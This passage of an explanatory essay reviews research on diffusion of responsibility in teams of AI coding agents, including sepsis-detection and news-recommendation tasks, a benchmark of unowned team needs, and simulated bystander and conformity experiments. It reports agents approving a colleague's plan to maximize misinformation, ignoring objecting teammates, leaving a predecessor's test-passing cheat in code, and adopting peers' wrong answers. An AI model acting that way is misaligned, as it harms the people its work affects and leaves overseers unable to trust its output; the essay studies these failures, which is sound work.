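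Across the five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases on average. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested, discovered and fixed, the advantage fell to about 4 points. By this estimate, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this figure does not show that the behaviours caused 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came from accounting for fixing, and a run in which an agent improves a failing program tends to end with a better program. Sonnet 4.6 also knew each run's final score before it read the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded, but knowing the score could still have affected which edits it counted as fixes.

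### What helped the teams

The researchers also tried changing how the teams worked. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with every coder. The table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team.

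| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 19 |

Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy. Some teams with both caught more cases than the single agent, but each extra patient they treated added $3,500 to the cost. Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

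Another failed remedy is more relevant to offices. The researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem, whichever part it came from. The safety lead had much the same duty and freedom to change other agents' work, so the main difference was that only one agent had that duty. This failure is better evidence of diffusion than the original gap, because here the agents shared a duty. It also agrees with the experiment at Meta, where reviews went faster once one engineer was named, and with the control-room studies, where people in pairs checked more if they expected individual feedback.

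The written specification seems to have made the program safer in a different way. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered failures, and the three behaviours accounted for only 6% of its benefit. The researchers suggest that it made each coder more cautious within its own part of the program.

### Constraints that get lost when work is divided

The evidence for diffusion was weaker in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set that was half misinformation. The program was supposed to keep misinformation to 5% of its recommendations and attract 5 million views, but meeting both targets was again impossible. With all five models, teams recommended more misinformation than single agents did. The gap was 3 percentage points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 points for the others.

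But testing, discovering and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. The estimates were fairly precise, so a shortage of runs does not explain this well, and something else probably caused most of the gap.

In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same two programming tasks and ten consulting assignments based on US enforcement actions. With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which consulting proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals lower on ethics, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

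In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams used a language model without them. Shen and colleagues found that when a manager divided up the work, ethical limits tended to get lost unless the instructions for each part stated them. A coder that never receives a limit may fail to apply it without assuming that another agent will. This is closer to the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA than to diffusion of responsibility.

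Some agents did object. In the consulting tasks, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. Shen and colleagues infer from the transcripts that each agent assumes ethics is someone else's responsibility, but they did not measure this.

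The gap between teams and single agents also varies by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but not in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their results may not apply to other developers' models.

### Agents that never notice the problem

A coder that sticks to its own part may be following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this can be sensible, since an agent that makes changes outside its assigned task can cause harm too. Human developers told Widder and Nafus about similar boundaries in their own work, and they expected somebody else to deal with problems in the finished system.

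*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 18 models from several developers, suggests that many agents never see the problem. In some of its tasks, a team needed something that was nobody's job. In one, a supplier warned a purchasing team that prices would rise on Monday, when an absent colleague had an £18,640 order planned. Claude Opus 5.5 read the warning four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the team's queue, where it would have found the colleague's order. GPT-6 Astra opened the queue and placed the order in time.

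In a closer study of six models, the agent had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When agents did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative less often on busy days, in 72% of runs compared with 92% on quiet days. These results fit a lapse at the first of Latané and Darley's five steps, noticing the event, better than one at the third, taking responsibility. But Wu et al. did not vary how many colleagues the agent had in these tasks, so they cannot say whether it would have looked harder if it had been the only one there.

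An agent that notices a problem does not always fix it. In other tasks, an agent took over from a weaker model that had already cheated. The leading models failed 56 of 165 such coding tasks, and in 44 of the failures the final code still contained the cheat. In many cases the agent had pointed out the cheat but had not removed it.

### Simulated bystanders

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) recreated Darley and Latané's seizure experiment with 26 agents running on the language model Llama-3-70B. They added software modules that simulated emotions or let an agent imagine what might happen next. The table shows the share of agents that helped.

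| Other bystanders | People in 1968 | Basic agents | Agents with emotions | Agents that imagine scenarios | Agents with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 62% | 96% | 88% | 62% | 69% |
| Four | 31% | 100% | 88% | 38% | 31% |

The basic agents showed no bystander effect, and adding simulated emotions alone barely changed this. The effect appeared when agents could imagine what might happen. At first sight, this supports the view that bystanders hold back because they predict what others will do, as in the volunteer's dilemma, rather than because they feel less responsible.

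However, the close match with the human figures is a reason for suspicion. Language models learn from text that describes famous experiments and their results, so an agent asked to imagine the scene may simply reproduce the published findings.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. The study used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which some people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the task looked routine, but it conformed 83% of the time when the instructions named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed either way. When Bose also told the larger one to be agreeable, it conformed 46% of the time in the named textbook version, but only 4% when the same task used invented symbols. No similar test of the simulated seizure seems to exist.

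*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) is mostly about conformity. Shehata and Li told models that other models had endorsed a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not swayed. Shehata and Li accept that their design cannot separate diffusion of responsibility from pressure to conform. Adopting peers' answer is also different from leaving a check to them.

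The objection about training data applies less to the sepsis experiment, because its instructions describe a programming job and do not resemble a famous study. Models may still have learned from ordinary office writing that a coder is responsible only for the assigned part.

### Whether diffusion needs a feeling

None of these studies shows whether a language model feels anything, and asking the agents would not settle the question. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game about risk that 764 people had already played. After each round, the players divided the credit or blame. People who claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures also tended to give their partner's interests less weight when choosing, although the link was weak. The link was even weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once Okada and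 colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They tested only one model, and the game did not involve checking, but the result gives some reason to doubt that an agent's statements about responsibility explain what it does.

Some researchers define diffusion without mentioning feelings. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding risks in companies' teams of agents, classes "responsibility diffusion" as a failure of delegation. Responsibility has diffused if a duty no longer has an owner after agents have passed the work along, and an auditor can look for this in the record of their messages and actions.

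The sepsis teams showed diffusion if the term requires only that an agent who would act when alone fails to act in a team. The first premise, that sharing a task lowers felt responsibility, would then not be needed to explain some missed checks. The procurement officer could care about honest claimants as much as ever, and the test could still go undone because it was neither her job nor the vendor's. Assigning one person to run the test, with the power to stop the letters, might help far more than making her feel more responsible.

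If diffusion of responsibility by definition requires feeling less responsible, nobody has shown that the agents experienced it. But their teams still missed checks that a single agent would have made, so investigators who find the same pattern in an office cannot conclude from that alone that anyone felt less responsible. People may also miss checks for different reasons than language models, which developers train to follow instructions closely.

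To find out whether the feeling matters in people, researchers would have to change it without changing anyone's duties. For example, an agency could randomly assign half of its procurement officers to meet claimants who had received mistaken letters. If those officers then tested more software than colleagues with the same job description, the feeling would be part of the reason officers test software.
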